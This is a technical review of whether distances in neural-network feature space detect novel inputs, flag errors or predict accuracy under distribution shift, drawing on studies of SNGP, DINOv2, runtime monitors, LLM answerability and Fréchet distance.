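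They split the covariance of the features into two parts, the spread of the class means and the spread of images within each class. With C classes, the first part covers at most C − 1 directions. If training shrinks the second part towards zero, those few directions hold nearly all the variance. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but after training on six types of colon tissue, its features had an effective rank of 5.2. (Effective rank estimates how many directions share the variance. It equals 5 when five directions share it equally.)

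The theorem limits how far nearest-neighbour scores can differ between familiar and novel inputs under these conditions. Let ε be the difference between the two groups within the class directions. Let τ² be an upper limit on the average squared length of the features outside those directions, for both groups. The two distributions of scores then differ by at most

ε + 4τ²

The difference here is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If ε = 0.02 and τ² = 0.01, the limit is 0.06. When familiar scores typically span a whole unit, a shift that small is nearly useless for setting a threshold.

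The term 4τ² comes from a lemma about squared distances. Nearest-neighbour scores use unsquared distances, for which the first step of the proof gives a term proportional to τ. This makes the bound looser when τ is small, but it still shrinks to zero as ε and τ do.

Mahalanobis distance magnifies directions in which the training data vary little, so it can detect differences along directions that the features suppress. But implementations usually add a small constant λ to every variance to keep the matrix inverse stable, which limits the suppressed directions' contribution to the squared distance to about τ²/λ. With τ² = 0.01, that limit is 0.01 if λ = 1 but 10 if λ = 0.001, so Mahalanobis distance largely misses these directions only when λ is large compared with τ².

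The theorem also assumes that novel inputs have little feature length outside the class directions, but they had more than familiar inputs did in 28 of 30 tests on the six data sets with the most severe collapse. The signal was weak but remained. In two other data sets, photographs of rocks and of household waste, images varied so much within each class that the features kept a high effective rank, about 62 and 13 times the number of classes, respectively.

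### Training that preserves distance

One response is to prevent collapse during training. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the best-known method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, or SNGP. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, extended it. The features should satisfy a two-sided condition, for positive constants m and M:

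m‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ M‖x − x′‖

The lower limit keeps the features of different inputs some distance apart, and the upper limit keeps a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features.

The method relies on residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If the correction changes by at most α times the distance between two inputs, with α below 1, the distance between the block's outputs is between 1 − α and 1 + α times the distance between the inputs. Spectral normalization enforces this limit by scaling down, after each training step, any weight matrix that can stretch a vector by too large a factor. SNGP also replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training points.

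The lower limit would make local generalization carry over from inputs to features. If the assumption holds with constant L for distances between raw inputs, it holds with constant L/m for distances between features. But m can be tiny. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, m is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, which makes the constant about a thousand times larger.

The assumption must also hold for raw inputs. For images, spectral normalization preserves distances between pixel values. A child stepping into the road may change far fewer pixels than a passing cloud, which changes nearly all of them. Liu, Padhy and colleagues themselves describe strict preservation as impossible and probably undesirable. Networks usually compress their inputs into fewer dimensions, and a tight limit pushes each block towards leaving its input unchanged, which lowers accuracy.

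Their experiments tested the two changes separately. The table gives the AUROC for detecting novel inputs when the score is the probability of the network's top answer. In the last row, the network is BERT, a language model trained to recognise 150 kinds of chatbot request, and the novel inputs are requests of other kinds.

| Familiar inputs | Novel inputs | Standard network | Spectral normalization only | Gaussian process only | Both (SNGP) |
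|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.798 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| Chatbot requests | Other requests | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 |

On images, nearly all of the gain came from the output layer. Spectral normalization alone made almost no difference, and the similar image sets remained about as hard to tell apart as before. On text, both changes helped.

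Later work also casts doubt on whether preserving distance is what helps. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, varied the strength of the constraints meant to preserve distance and found no strong relation to how well the methods detected novel inputs. They suspect that Euclidean distance between images is not meaningful enough to be worth preserving. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that two-sided constraints did reduce collapse, mostly because of the residual connections, while training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse. But when the researchers forced a digit classifier to keep information about colour, it performed worse on coloured digits, possibly because the extra feature introduced misleading correlations.

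SNGP remains in use. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, ranks it among the strongest methods that need only one model. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) applies spectral normalization and also tries the cruder alternative of appending the raw input to the feature vector. The distance between two inputs' representations is then at least as large as the distance between the raw inputs, so different inputs can never have the same representation. However, every irrelevant difference between the inputs also adds to the distance.

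### Broader training data

Training on more varied data can lead a network to keep more features, and Li and colleagues accept that this helps. On ImageNet-OOD, with the network's largest raw output as the score, the miss rate was 84.6 percent for ResNet-18 and 44.8 percent for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data.

They argue that scale does not remove the underlying problem. Even for that model, the oracle's irreducible error was more than 5 percent, and across twelve models this error fell very slowly as model size increased. The best ordinary detector also performed well below the oracle, and much of that gap again came from irrelevant directions.

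Part of the apparent improvement is because the "novel" classes are not new to the larger models. ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that some networks use for pretraining. When Li and colleagues compared 54 models, those networks were much better at detecting these pictures as novel than others with nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet. Wide pretraining still helps a deployed agent, since fewer things will be new to it. But results on such a benchmark are little guide to how the agent will handle something that its pretraining also lacked.

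Engineers can also train the network directly on examples of unfamiliar things. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It assigned bottles and cans to "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. In another experiment, they trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about a large set of outside images. This improved its detection of most kinds of novel image, but it also reduced the transfer of competence that the detector was meant to track, with accuracy on altered or differently sourced pictures of familiar classes falling by more than 10 percent.

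### Features from a second model

Another option is to compute distances with a separate, broadly trained model and use the specialised one only for decisions. Yang and colleagues tested this with a small version of DINOv2 on eight single-domain data sets. They report the false-alarm rate, the percentage of familiar images wrongly flagged as novel when the threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the novel ones.

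Mahalanobis distance on DINOv2's unchanged features had a false-alarm rate of only 1.09 percent for images from other domains, such as a satellite picture shown to a tissue classifier, compared with 25.55 percent on the features of a ResNet-50 trained on the task. But when the novel images were new classes from the same domain, such as an unfamiliar tissue type, the rates were 81.21 percent for DINOv2 and 70.12 percent for the ResNet-50. DINOv2's features represented the difference between tissue and satellite images very well, but not the finer differences between tissues.

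Ordinary training on the task does not give the broad model both strengths. After such training on each data set, the same small DINOv2's false-alarm rate for other domains rose from 1.09 to 22.30 percent.

Yang and colleagues therefore use DINOv2 as a teacher during training. They take the teacher's features for each training image and remove the directions that separate the classes. The remainder reflects properties such as texture, style and equipment. A small additional network has to predict this remainder from the specialised network's features, while the specialised network learns to classify as usual. Its features must then retain information that it could lose if trained only to classify. After training, they discard both the teacher and the additional network, so the finished model takes no extra computation to run.

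For the ResNet-50, this lowered the false-alarm rate of Mahalanobis distance from 25.55 to 13.94 percent on other domains, and from 70.12 to 59.07 percent on new classes in the same domain. The effective rank for colon tissue rose from 5.2 to 12.1. Classification accuracy improved on average but fell by 4.1 points on photographs of yoga poses. When a DINOv2 student learned from a DINOv2 teacher, the false-alarm rate on other domains fell only from 22.30 to 21.46 percent, probably because the two already had similar features.

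Yang and colleagues consider detecting new classes within a domain a largely unsolved problem. An agent that must catch 95 percent of new classes would also ask for help on 59 percent of the images it already knows how to handle.

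## Whether distance tells right answers from wrong ones

Detecting novelty helps an agent only so far as novel inputs are the ones it gets wrong.

Some invented counts for 1,000 inputs show how much this matters:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Novel input | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

Suppose a detector flags all 100 novel inputs and nothing else, so that its AUROC for novelty is 1. It catches 30 of the 75 errors, a recall of 40 percent, and only 30 of its 100 flags are errors, a precision of 30 percent. It misses the other 45 errors because they fall on the 900 familiar inputs, 5 percent of which the model gets wrong. An agent relying on this detector would ask 70 unnecessary questions and make 45 mistakes without asking. The detector's AUROC for errors, counting ties as half, is only 0.66.

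### What a perfect novelty detector misses

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured on real networks how much the inputs that are novel to a model differ from the inputs it gets wrong. They call the inputs it gets wrong "out-of-model-scope". A monitor is a component that decides which of the model's answers to reject, and an ideal one would reject the answer to every out-of-model-scope input and no others. If engineers retrain a network on the same data, it will probably make different mistakes, so different inputs will be out-of-model-scope even though the same inputs are novel.

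Guérin and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers as familiar images, and paired each of these three sets with nine shifted sets. Three of the nine contained classes the network had never learned, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the familiar images, and three contained images altered to fool the network. With two network designs, DenseNet and ResNet, this made 54 test cases. The researchers knew which set each image came from, so they could use that as the output of a perfect novelty detector instead of building one.

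For unknown classes, the perfect detector's precision was 1, since a network cannot answer correctly when the right answer is not among its options. Its median recall was below 0.93, so in at least half of these cases it missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. For altered images and deliberate attacks, recall was even lower, and precision dropped considerably because the networks still classified many of these images correctly.

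Even the recall of 0.93 is flattering, because it depends on how common novel inputs are. If a share p of inputs belongs to unknown classes and the model gets a share e of familiar inputs wrong, a perfect novelty detector's recall for errors is

p / (p + (1 − p)e)

With e = 0.075, precision is 0.93 when half the inputs are novel, but only about 0.12 when one in a hundred is. Benchmarks often contain about as many novel images as familiar ones, but most deployed systems probably receive novel inputs much less often.

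The boundary between familiar and novel inputs is also unclear. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images, and a ResNet's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent on the originals to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 percent at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. If the images at factor 2 count as novel, an agent that asks about all of them asks unnecessarily about four times in five. If they count as familiar, it makes about three times as many unflagged errors on them as on the originals. Guérin and colleagues recommend testing monitors directly on errors, because judging whether an answer is right doesn't require drawing this boundary, at least for images that people have labelled.

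### Do the best novelty detectors also find the most errors?

A novelty benchmark could still be useful if it ranked monitors in the right order. Guérin and colleagues tested this with six monitors. Two of them, Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, used the network's final features. Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the training features and flags anything outside them. The other four used the network's outputs. Two of these were the probability of the top answer and an energy score that combines all the raw outputs. The last two were the same scores computed after ReAct, which clips unusually large feature values.

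The two rankings did not match. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors, but its recall did not stand out for novel images. ReAct's benefit was also clearer in the error tests. An engineer who chose a monitor from novelty results alone could therefore pick the wrong one. However, the comparison leaves out the problem of setting a threshold. Outside-the-Box doesn't need one, but for every other monitor Guérin and colleagues used the threshold that worked best on the test, which a deployed system would not know.

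Guérin and colleagues also improved a monitor slightly by leaving out training images that the network misclassified. Monitors usually treat all the training data as examples of safe inputs, including those the network gets wrong. One ResNet misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and in a two-dimensional picture of the features many of these lay far from the rest of their class. A box has to be much larger to include such a point. With the misclassified images left out, the average recall for errors of a simple version of Outside-the-Box rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while its average precision stayed at 0.68. This step takes almost no extra work and would be easy to add to a nearest-neighbour store.

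### Errors on familiar images

In the largest recent comparison, some feature-based scores revealed little about errors on familiar inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 ResNet-50 networks, each trained on ImageNet in a different way. The novel images came from eight data sets, ranging from classes that closely resemble ImageNet's to handwritten digits and artificial patterns.

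Krumpl and colleagues report separate results for three methods: the probability of the top answer, nearest-neighbour distance, and GRAM, which compares correlations among features at many layers with those in the training data. The table gives the AUROC for three tasks.

| Task | Top probability | Nearest neighbour | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong familiar images against right ones | 0.848 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
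| Novel images against right familiar ones | 0.907 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Novel images against wrong familiar ones | 0.677 | 0.840 | 0.897 |

On familiar images, nearest-neighbour distance distinguished right answers from wrong ones only moderately better than chance, and GRAM did no better than chance. Krumpl and colleagues count this in GRAM's favour, because they want a score that measures novelty regardless of whether the network is right. But an agent deciding whether to trust its own answer would get no help from GRAM on familiar inputs.

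A small example shows why distance and confidence differ in this way. Suppose two equally common classes have Gaussian distributions with means at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and a variance of 1 in every direction. At a point (x, y), the probability of the second class is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). The points (0, 0) and (2, 0) are both at distance 1 from the nearest mean. At the first, the two classes are equally likely, so either answer is right half the time. At the second, the best answer is right about 98 percent of the time. The classifier's confidence differs clearly between the two points, but distance to the nearest mean is the same because it ignores direction.

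Confidence has the opposite weakness, because it can be high for inputs unlike the training data. The point (12, 0) is 11 standard deviations from the nearest mean, so a distance measure would flag it, but the same formula gives a probability very close to 1.

### The case for detecting novelty

The third row of the table is a good argument for distance. Top probability often failed to separate novel images from familiar ones that the network got wrong, while nearest-neighbour distance still separated them fairly well. When an input belongs to an unknown class, every available answer is wrong, so flagging it is never a false alarm. If all 100 novel inputs in the invented example at the start of this section had belonged to unknown classes, the perfect detector would have caught 100 of 145 errors with no false alarms.

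Before deployment, engineers can use a labelled test set to estimate the error rate on familiar inputs and decide whether it is low enough for the job, but they cannot do this for inputs that nobody has anticipated. A novelty detector can flag inputs to which the estimate may not apply, even if it cannot identify the individual mistakes on familiar inputs that the estimate already counts.

These are reasons to use both kinds of monitor. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, propose combining monitors for aircraft software that finds the runway in images taken during landing. One kind checks that conditions such as weather and lighting are those the system was designed for, another looks for inputs unlike the training data, and a third looks for signs of failure in the model's internal features or outputs.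 They stress that many inputs that could cause a failure do not, and that some failures cannot be traced to anything unusual in the input. The combination is worth its extra false alarms only if each kind of monitor catches errors that the others miss.

### How training recipes change the scores

Krumpl and colleagues also found that methods for making a classifier more accurate can make novel inputs harder to detect. They looked closely at three of these methods. MixUp trains the network on blends of two images, CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another, and TorchVision 2 combines both with several other techniques. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and the miss rate for iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, under two scores based on the network's outputs.

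| Training | Accuracy (%) | Miss rate, largest raw output (%) | Miss rate, ReAct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 76.2 | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| MixUp | 77.6 | 57.7 | 40.5 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 70.9 | 58.5 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 77.5 | 88.6 |

ReAct failed to flag about one in six novel photographs with the original recipe and almost nine in ten with the most accurate network.

The recipes compress the features, so that from the original network to TorchVision 2 the feature vectors became shorter and less spread out, and they varied in fewer directions. The share of feature values close to zero rose more than a hundredfold. ReAct relies on novel images producing a particular pattern of unusually large values, which the recipes change. The performance of nearest-neighbour distance, relative Mahalanobis distance and GRAM fell comparatively little, because they depend less on the absolute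 size of the features. Averaged over all the models, GRAM's AUROC was about 2 points lower than on the original network.

This supports distance-based scores, but only as novelty detectors. GRAM remained stable across training recipes but still failed to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Krumpl and colleagues also measured the sources of variation in AUROC. The choice of method alone accounted for 7 percent, the choice of model alone for 10 percent, and the pairing of method and model for 21 percent. A good result on one network is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work on another. The detailed analysis covers only one network design, although a smaller test on four vision transformers gave similar results.

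### Gradual shifts

Outside benchmarks, inputs often drift gradually from the training data, as when a camera lens gets dirty or daylight fades. A useful score would rise as the model made errors more often, and be highest for the inputs the model gets wrong. Postels and colleagues tested this in 2021 on networks designed to give an uncertainty score from a single run. They added 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths to CIFAR images and to photographs of city streets. They also created driving scenes in a simulator, lowering the sun from midday to just below the horizon and increasing the rain in four steps. On the street and driving scenes, the network had to label every pixel.

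The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones across all strengths of shift. Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the possible answers. An ensemble combines several separately trained networks. SNGP is the distance-preserving method with a Gaussian-process output layer. MIR and DDU both fit Gaussians to the features and treat low density as a sign of uncertainty, so their scores are closely related to Mahalanobis distance.

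| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | City streets | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, standard network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| MIR (feature density) | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DDU (feature density) | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

The feature-density scores did worse than plain entropy in seven of eight comparisons. In the simulated driving scenes, DDU was slightly worse than guessing, so it tended to rate wrongly labelled pixels as a little more familiar than correctly labelled ones. Yet these methods had done well at detecting novel images. Postels and colleagues explain that the features contain information about correctness but also much else, and a density score mixes the two. SNGP also uses distance, but it takes its uncertainty from the predicted class probabilities.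 It beat entropy on three of the four data sets and practically tied on the other.

Feature density did better in a study of networks that predict a number instead of a class. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, trained networks to give a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. They then withheld predictions for images whose features had low density, with the threshold set to withhold 5 percent of predictions on familiar images.

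In one test, the network counted cells in artificial microscope images. It was trained on images with 50 to 150 cells and tested on images with 1 to 200. When it answered every time, the ranges it gave contained the true count only about 54 percent of the time. When it could decline, it answered for 54 percent of the images, and its ranges were right for about 89 percent of those. These figures imply that its ranges for the declined images would have been right only about 13 percent of the time, so the score mostly separated the images the network could handle from those it could not.

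The result was very different for ultrasound images of the heart. The network learned to estimate the volume of the left ventricle from images taken at the end of a contraction, when the volume is small, and the test images came from just before a contraction, when it is large. Using feature density, the network declined 29 percent of the images, but the share of correct ranges rose only from about 73 to 75 percent. The ranges for the declined images would have been right about 68 percent of the time, nearly as often as the rest. The score detected a difference between the two groups of images, but that difference had little to do with which ranges were wrong.

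The same pattern held across all twelve data sets. Feature density brought the ranges' coverage close to 90 percent on the six artificial ones, but gave only marginal gains on the six real ones. It still did better on the real ones than the network's own variance estimate, though neither did well. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain the difference between artificial and real images, but they suggest that real images may need a better model of density.

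Both studies used fairly small convolutional networks, and neither tested features from the large pretrained models that engineers now often start with, so their exact figures may be out of date. But the problem they identified does not depend on network size, because a density score is computed without using the right answer.

### Unanswerable questions

The boundary between familiar and novel is even harder to draw for language models, because their training data cover so much. One alternative is to choose a set of answerable questions and measure how far a new question lies from them. Du (2026) tried this in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, using Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The distance is available before the model starts to answer, so a system could use it to decide whether to send the question to a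 person instead.

Du wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts in which only one had an answer. The factual set included "capital of France" paired with "capital of France in 2050". The unanswerable mathematics prompts asked for things such as the largest prime number, and the unanswerable code prompts included expressions that cause an error or never finish. For each prompt, Du averaged the last layer's vectors over all the words and subtracted the overall mean. The score was the cosine distance between the resulting vector and the average vector for answerable prompts of the same type. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

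| Type of prompt | Pairs | Distance, answerable (Llama) | Distance, unanswerable (Llama) | Result across the three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 0.676 | 1.055 | Clear difference in all three |
| Code | 30 | 0.889 | 1.195 | Significant only in Qwen |
| Facts | 10 | 0.326 | 0.406 | No significant difference |

For mathematics, the AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.84, better than searching the model's answer for words such as "undefined". Du suggests that a mathematical contradiction disturbs the structure of a prompt, while a question about an imaginary country looks like a question about a real one. That is plausible, but ten factual pairs are too few to rule out a weaker effect, and the unanswerable prompts were farther away in all three models, by about half to three-quarters of a standard deviation.

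The AUROC behind the positive result could be lower on new prompts. Each answerable prompt helped determine the average from which Du measured its distance, which made that distance a little shorter. The distance may also partly reflect a change of subject in the wording of the pairs. In all three models, the same 19 of the 50 unanswerable mathematics prompts lay closer to the average factual question than to the average mathematics question, and some of these replaced a number with an unknown quantity, such as the current number of active volcanoes. The difference was largest in the early layers, between layers 2 and 5, which would fit either explanation.

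Even a perfect score for answerability would not predict whether a model is about to make a mistake. Two of the prompts farthest from the answerable ones asked for the next prime after the largest prime and for the value of π for a square. Both were far from the answerable ones in Qwen and Llama, but Qwen correctly said that they had no answer, while Llama made one up. The distance was a property of the question, but how each model responded depended on its training. A score for answerability also cannot identify ordinary questions that the model gets wrong.

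Du's score uses no examples of unanswerable questions, so it must treat a departure in any direction as a warning. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) uses labelled examples to find one relevant direction, the difference between the average features of unanswerable and answerable questions. It scores a new question by how far its features extend in that direction. The strongest competing method did slightly better on the data set it was trained on, but the single direction transferred better to other data sets. Shifting a model's features in this direction also made the model decline to answer, which is evidence that the model uses this information.

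## Whether distance predicts accuracy on a new dataset or language

A hospital that wants to use an X-ray classifier trained elsewhere needs to know how accurate it will be on the hospital's own scans. If the hospital has thousands of scans but no labels, it cannot measure accuracy directly. It could instead run the scans through the network and estimate accuracy from the distance between the distribution of their feature vectors and that of the training data. This is less demanding than using distance to find errors on single inputs, because the estimate only has to get the overall error rate right.

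### The Fréchet distance

A common measure of the gap between two clouds is the Fréchet distance. It summarizes each cloud by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first part measures how far apart the centres are, and the second measures how much the clouds differ in spread and shape. With one feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training data, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 on the new data, the distance is 9 + 1 = 10.

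Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, tested whether this distance predicts accuracy. They needed many labelled datasets, so they made 3,000 sets of handwritten digits and 1,600 sets of photographs from labelled images that the classifier had not trained on. They replaced the backgrounds with patches of other photographs and applied three of six alterations, such as rotation or a change of brightness. The labels stayed the same, so they could measure accuracy on each set.

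The rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91 for both digits and photographs, where −1 would mean that a more distant set always had lower accuracy. Deng and Zheng then fitted a straight line to the altered sets and used it to predict accuracy on five real datasets. They also trained a small neural network to predict accuracy from the distance, the mean and a summary of the covariance.

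| Real dataset | True accuracy (%) | Predicted from distance (%) | Predicted by neural network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| Handwritten digits (USPS) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| Pascal photographs | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Caltech photographs | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet photographs | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 |

Distance alone predicted accuracy worst on USPS and Caltech. Caltech's photographs show prominent objects against plain backgrounds, which makes them easy to classify but very unlike the cluttered training photographs. The distance was therefore large, although the classifier was more accurate on Caltech than on the other two photograph collections. The neural network predicted better, perhaps because it could learn from the altered sets that some large differences don't lower accuracy.

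In *Radio Galaxy Zoo*, Slijepcevic, Scaife and colleagues (2022) found a similarly strong correlation in astronomy. They trained a network to sort radio galaxies into two classes, using 65 labelled images and a large pool of unlabelled ones from a different catalogue. Many objects in the pool were too small to show any structure. As the astronomers raised the minimum size for inclusion, the Fréchet distance between the catalogues fell and test accuracy rose, with a correlation of magnitude 0.92.

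But Slijepcevic and colleagues took their test images from the labelled catalogue, so the distance predicted how useful the unlabelled pool would be for training, not how accurate the network would be on that pool. The results were also noisy enough to need 30 runs, and the team concluded that the distance could not replace training and testing a model.

### Why a distance works for one kind of shift and fails for another

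Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tested these distances more stringently. They took 12 networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a line relating each distance to the drop in accuracy on artificially corrupted images. They then used these lines to predict the drop on other corruptions and on six natural shifts, including sketches, video frames and newly collected ImageNet-style photographs.

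They compared the distances with two measures based on the network's confidence in its top answer. The first uses average confidence on the new data as an estimate of accuracy. The second, difference of confidences, is the drop in average confidence from familiar data to new data. Suppose a network has 80 percent accuracy and 85 percent average confidence on familiar images, and 70 percent average confidence on new ones. The first measure gives an estimate of 70 percent accuracy on the new images. The second is a drop of 15 points, so if accuracy falls by the same amount, the estimate is 80 − 15 = 65 percent. The subtraction removes any overconfidence that is the same on both datasets.

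On other corruptions, the Fréchet distance and difference of confidences tied for best, with an average error of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for average confidence. On natural shifts, the average error was 5.0 points for difference of confidences and 9.2 for average confidence. None of the feature-space distances beat average confidence on these shifts, a failure that testing only on corruptions would have missed. The closest was maximum mean discrepancy, at about 10 points. It is the largest gap between the two datasets' averages for any function in a chosen family of smooth functions of the features.

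For example, suppose a network has one feature and two equally common classes, with means at −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The network assigns values below 0 to the first class and values above 0 to the second.

| Change in the new data | Fréchet distance | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84 |
| Both classes move right by 1 | 1 | 74 |
| Both classes move right by 2 | 4 | 58 |
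| Classes move apart, to −3 and 3 | 3.1 | 99.9 |
| Classes swap places | 0 | 16 |

When the classes only move right, accuracy falls steadily with distance, and a line fitted to such shifts would predict it well. When the classes move apart, the same line would predict 58 to 74 percent accuracy, although the network is almost always right. When they swap places, the distance doesn't change. The formula measures how much the features moved, but accuracy depends on whether they crossed the boundary between the classes.

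Confidence can also mislead. If the network's confidence is accurate on the original data, moving both classes right by 2 raises its average confidence from 84 to about 91 percent because more inputs lie far from the boundary, even though many of them are on the wrong side.

### Estimating accuracy without labels today

Difference of confidences has not kept its advantage in broader tests. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it measured how closely each method's ranking of the models matched their ranking by true accuracy. The table gives the rank correlation for four methods on five of the datasets.

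| New data | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.884 | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.903 |
| Fresh ImageNet-style photographs | 0.958 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.323 |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | −0.506 | 0.296 | −0.637 | 0.747 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | −0.752 | 0.052 | −0.530 | 0.782 |
| Online comments | −0.096 | 0.806 | 0.818 | −0.850 |

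Thresholded confidence starts from a network's error rate on labelled familiar data. If that rate is 8 percent, the method finds the confidence level below which 8 percent of familiar inputs fall. If 20 percent of new inputs fall below the same level, it estimates a 20 percent error rate. Agreement estimates accuracy from how often different models give the same answers. Dispersion groups the new inputs by predicted class and measures how far the groups' centres lie from the overall centre in feature space, on the theory that well-separated groups mean accurate predictions. It doesn't measure distance from the training data.

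Dispersion did well on the tissue slides and X-rays, where the other three methods failed, but it ranked models almost in reverse order of accuracy on the comments. Most methods worked on artificial corruptions but often failed on natural shifts. The hardest datasets tested models on groups that didn't fit a misleading pattern in the training data. Networks trained on celebrity photographs associated blond hair with women and misclassified blond men with high confidence. But nearly every method worked on a dataset where mainly the backgrounds changed. Yu and colleagues suggest that the relation between images and labels stayed much the same there.

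*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most label-free estimation methods assume that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for a given input does not.

Newer methods can use a second model to check the first. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use CLIP, a model trained on a broad range of images with text. Their method, FRAP, rescales CLIP's confidence to match that of the network under test, then blends the two models' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident model. It estimates accuracy from how closely the network's predictions match the blend.

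Across 18 test sets, FRAP's estimates were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, compared with 6.7 for the next-best method, 8.5 for thresholded confidence, 12.3 for average confidence and 12.7 for difference of confidences. No method was best on every test set. FRAP was off by only 2.1 points on natural variants of CIFAR-10 but by 12.4 on digits, where difference of confidences was off by 2.0. An average error of six or seven points may be small enough for comparing models, but it is large for deciding whether a model is safe to use.

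### A bound on the error

A classic theorem shows why no distance between unlabelled inputs can settle the matter. In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved that, for any classifier h in a given class of classifiers,

new error(h) ≤ old error(h) + D + λ

D measures how far the two datasets diverge. Any two classifiers in the class disagree at some rate on the old data and at some rate on the new, and D is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. One can estimate D without labels because it depends only on the classifiers' predictions. λ is the lowest sum of old and new error that a single classifier in the class can achieve. If the old error is 0.05, D is 0.20 and λ is 0.10, the new error is at most 0.35.

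A small distance helps only if λ is also small, and *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that one generally cannot estimate λ without labels for the new data.

Han Zhao and colleagues gave a counterexample in 2019 in which the features match perfectly and the classifier is always wrong on the new inputs. The old inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 0 in the left half and label 1 in the right. The new inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 in the left half and label 0 in the right. A simple classifier that answers 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere labels every input correctly, so λ is zero.

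Now suppose a network computes its feature by adding 1 to every old input and subtracting 1 from every new one. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every distance between the two distributions is zero. But the labels are reversed. For example, an old input with feature 0.2 has label 0, while a new input with the same feature has label 1. A classifier that is perfect on the old inputs is therefore wrong on every new one. Every classifier's error rates on old and new inputs add up to 1, so matching the features has raised λ from 0 to 1. This matters in practice because some training methods deliberately match the features of old and new data.

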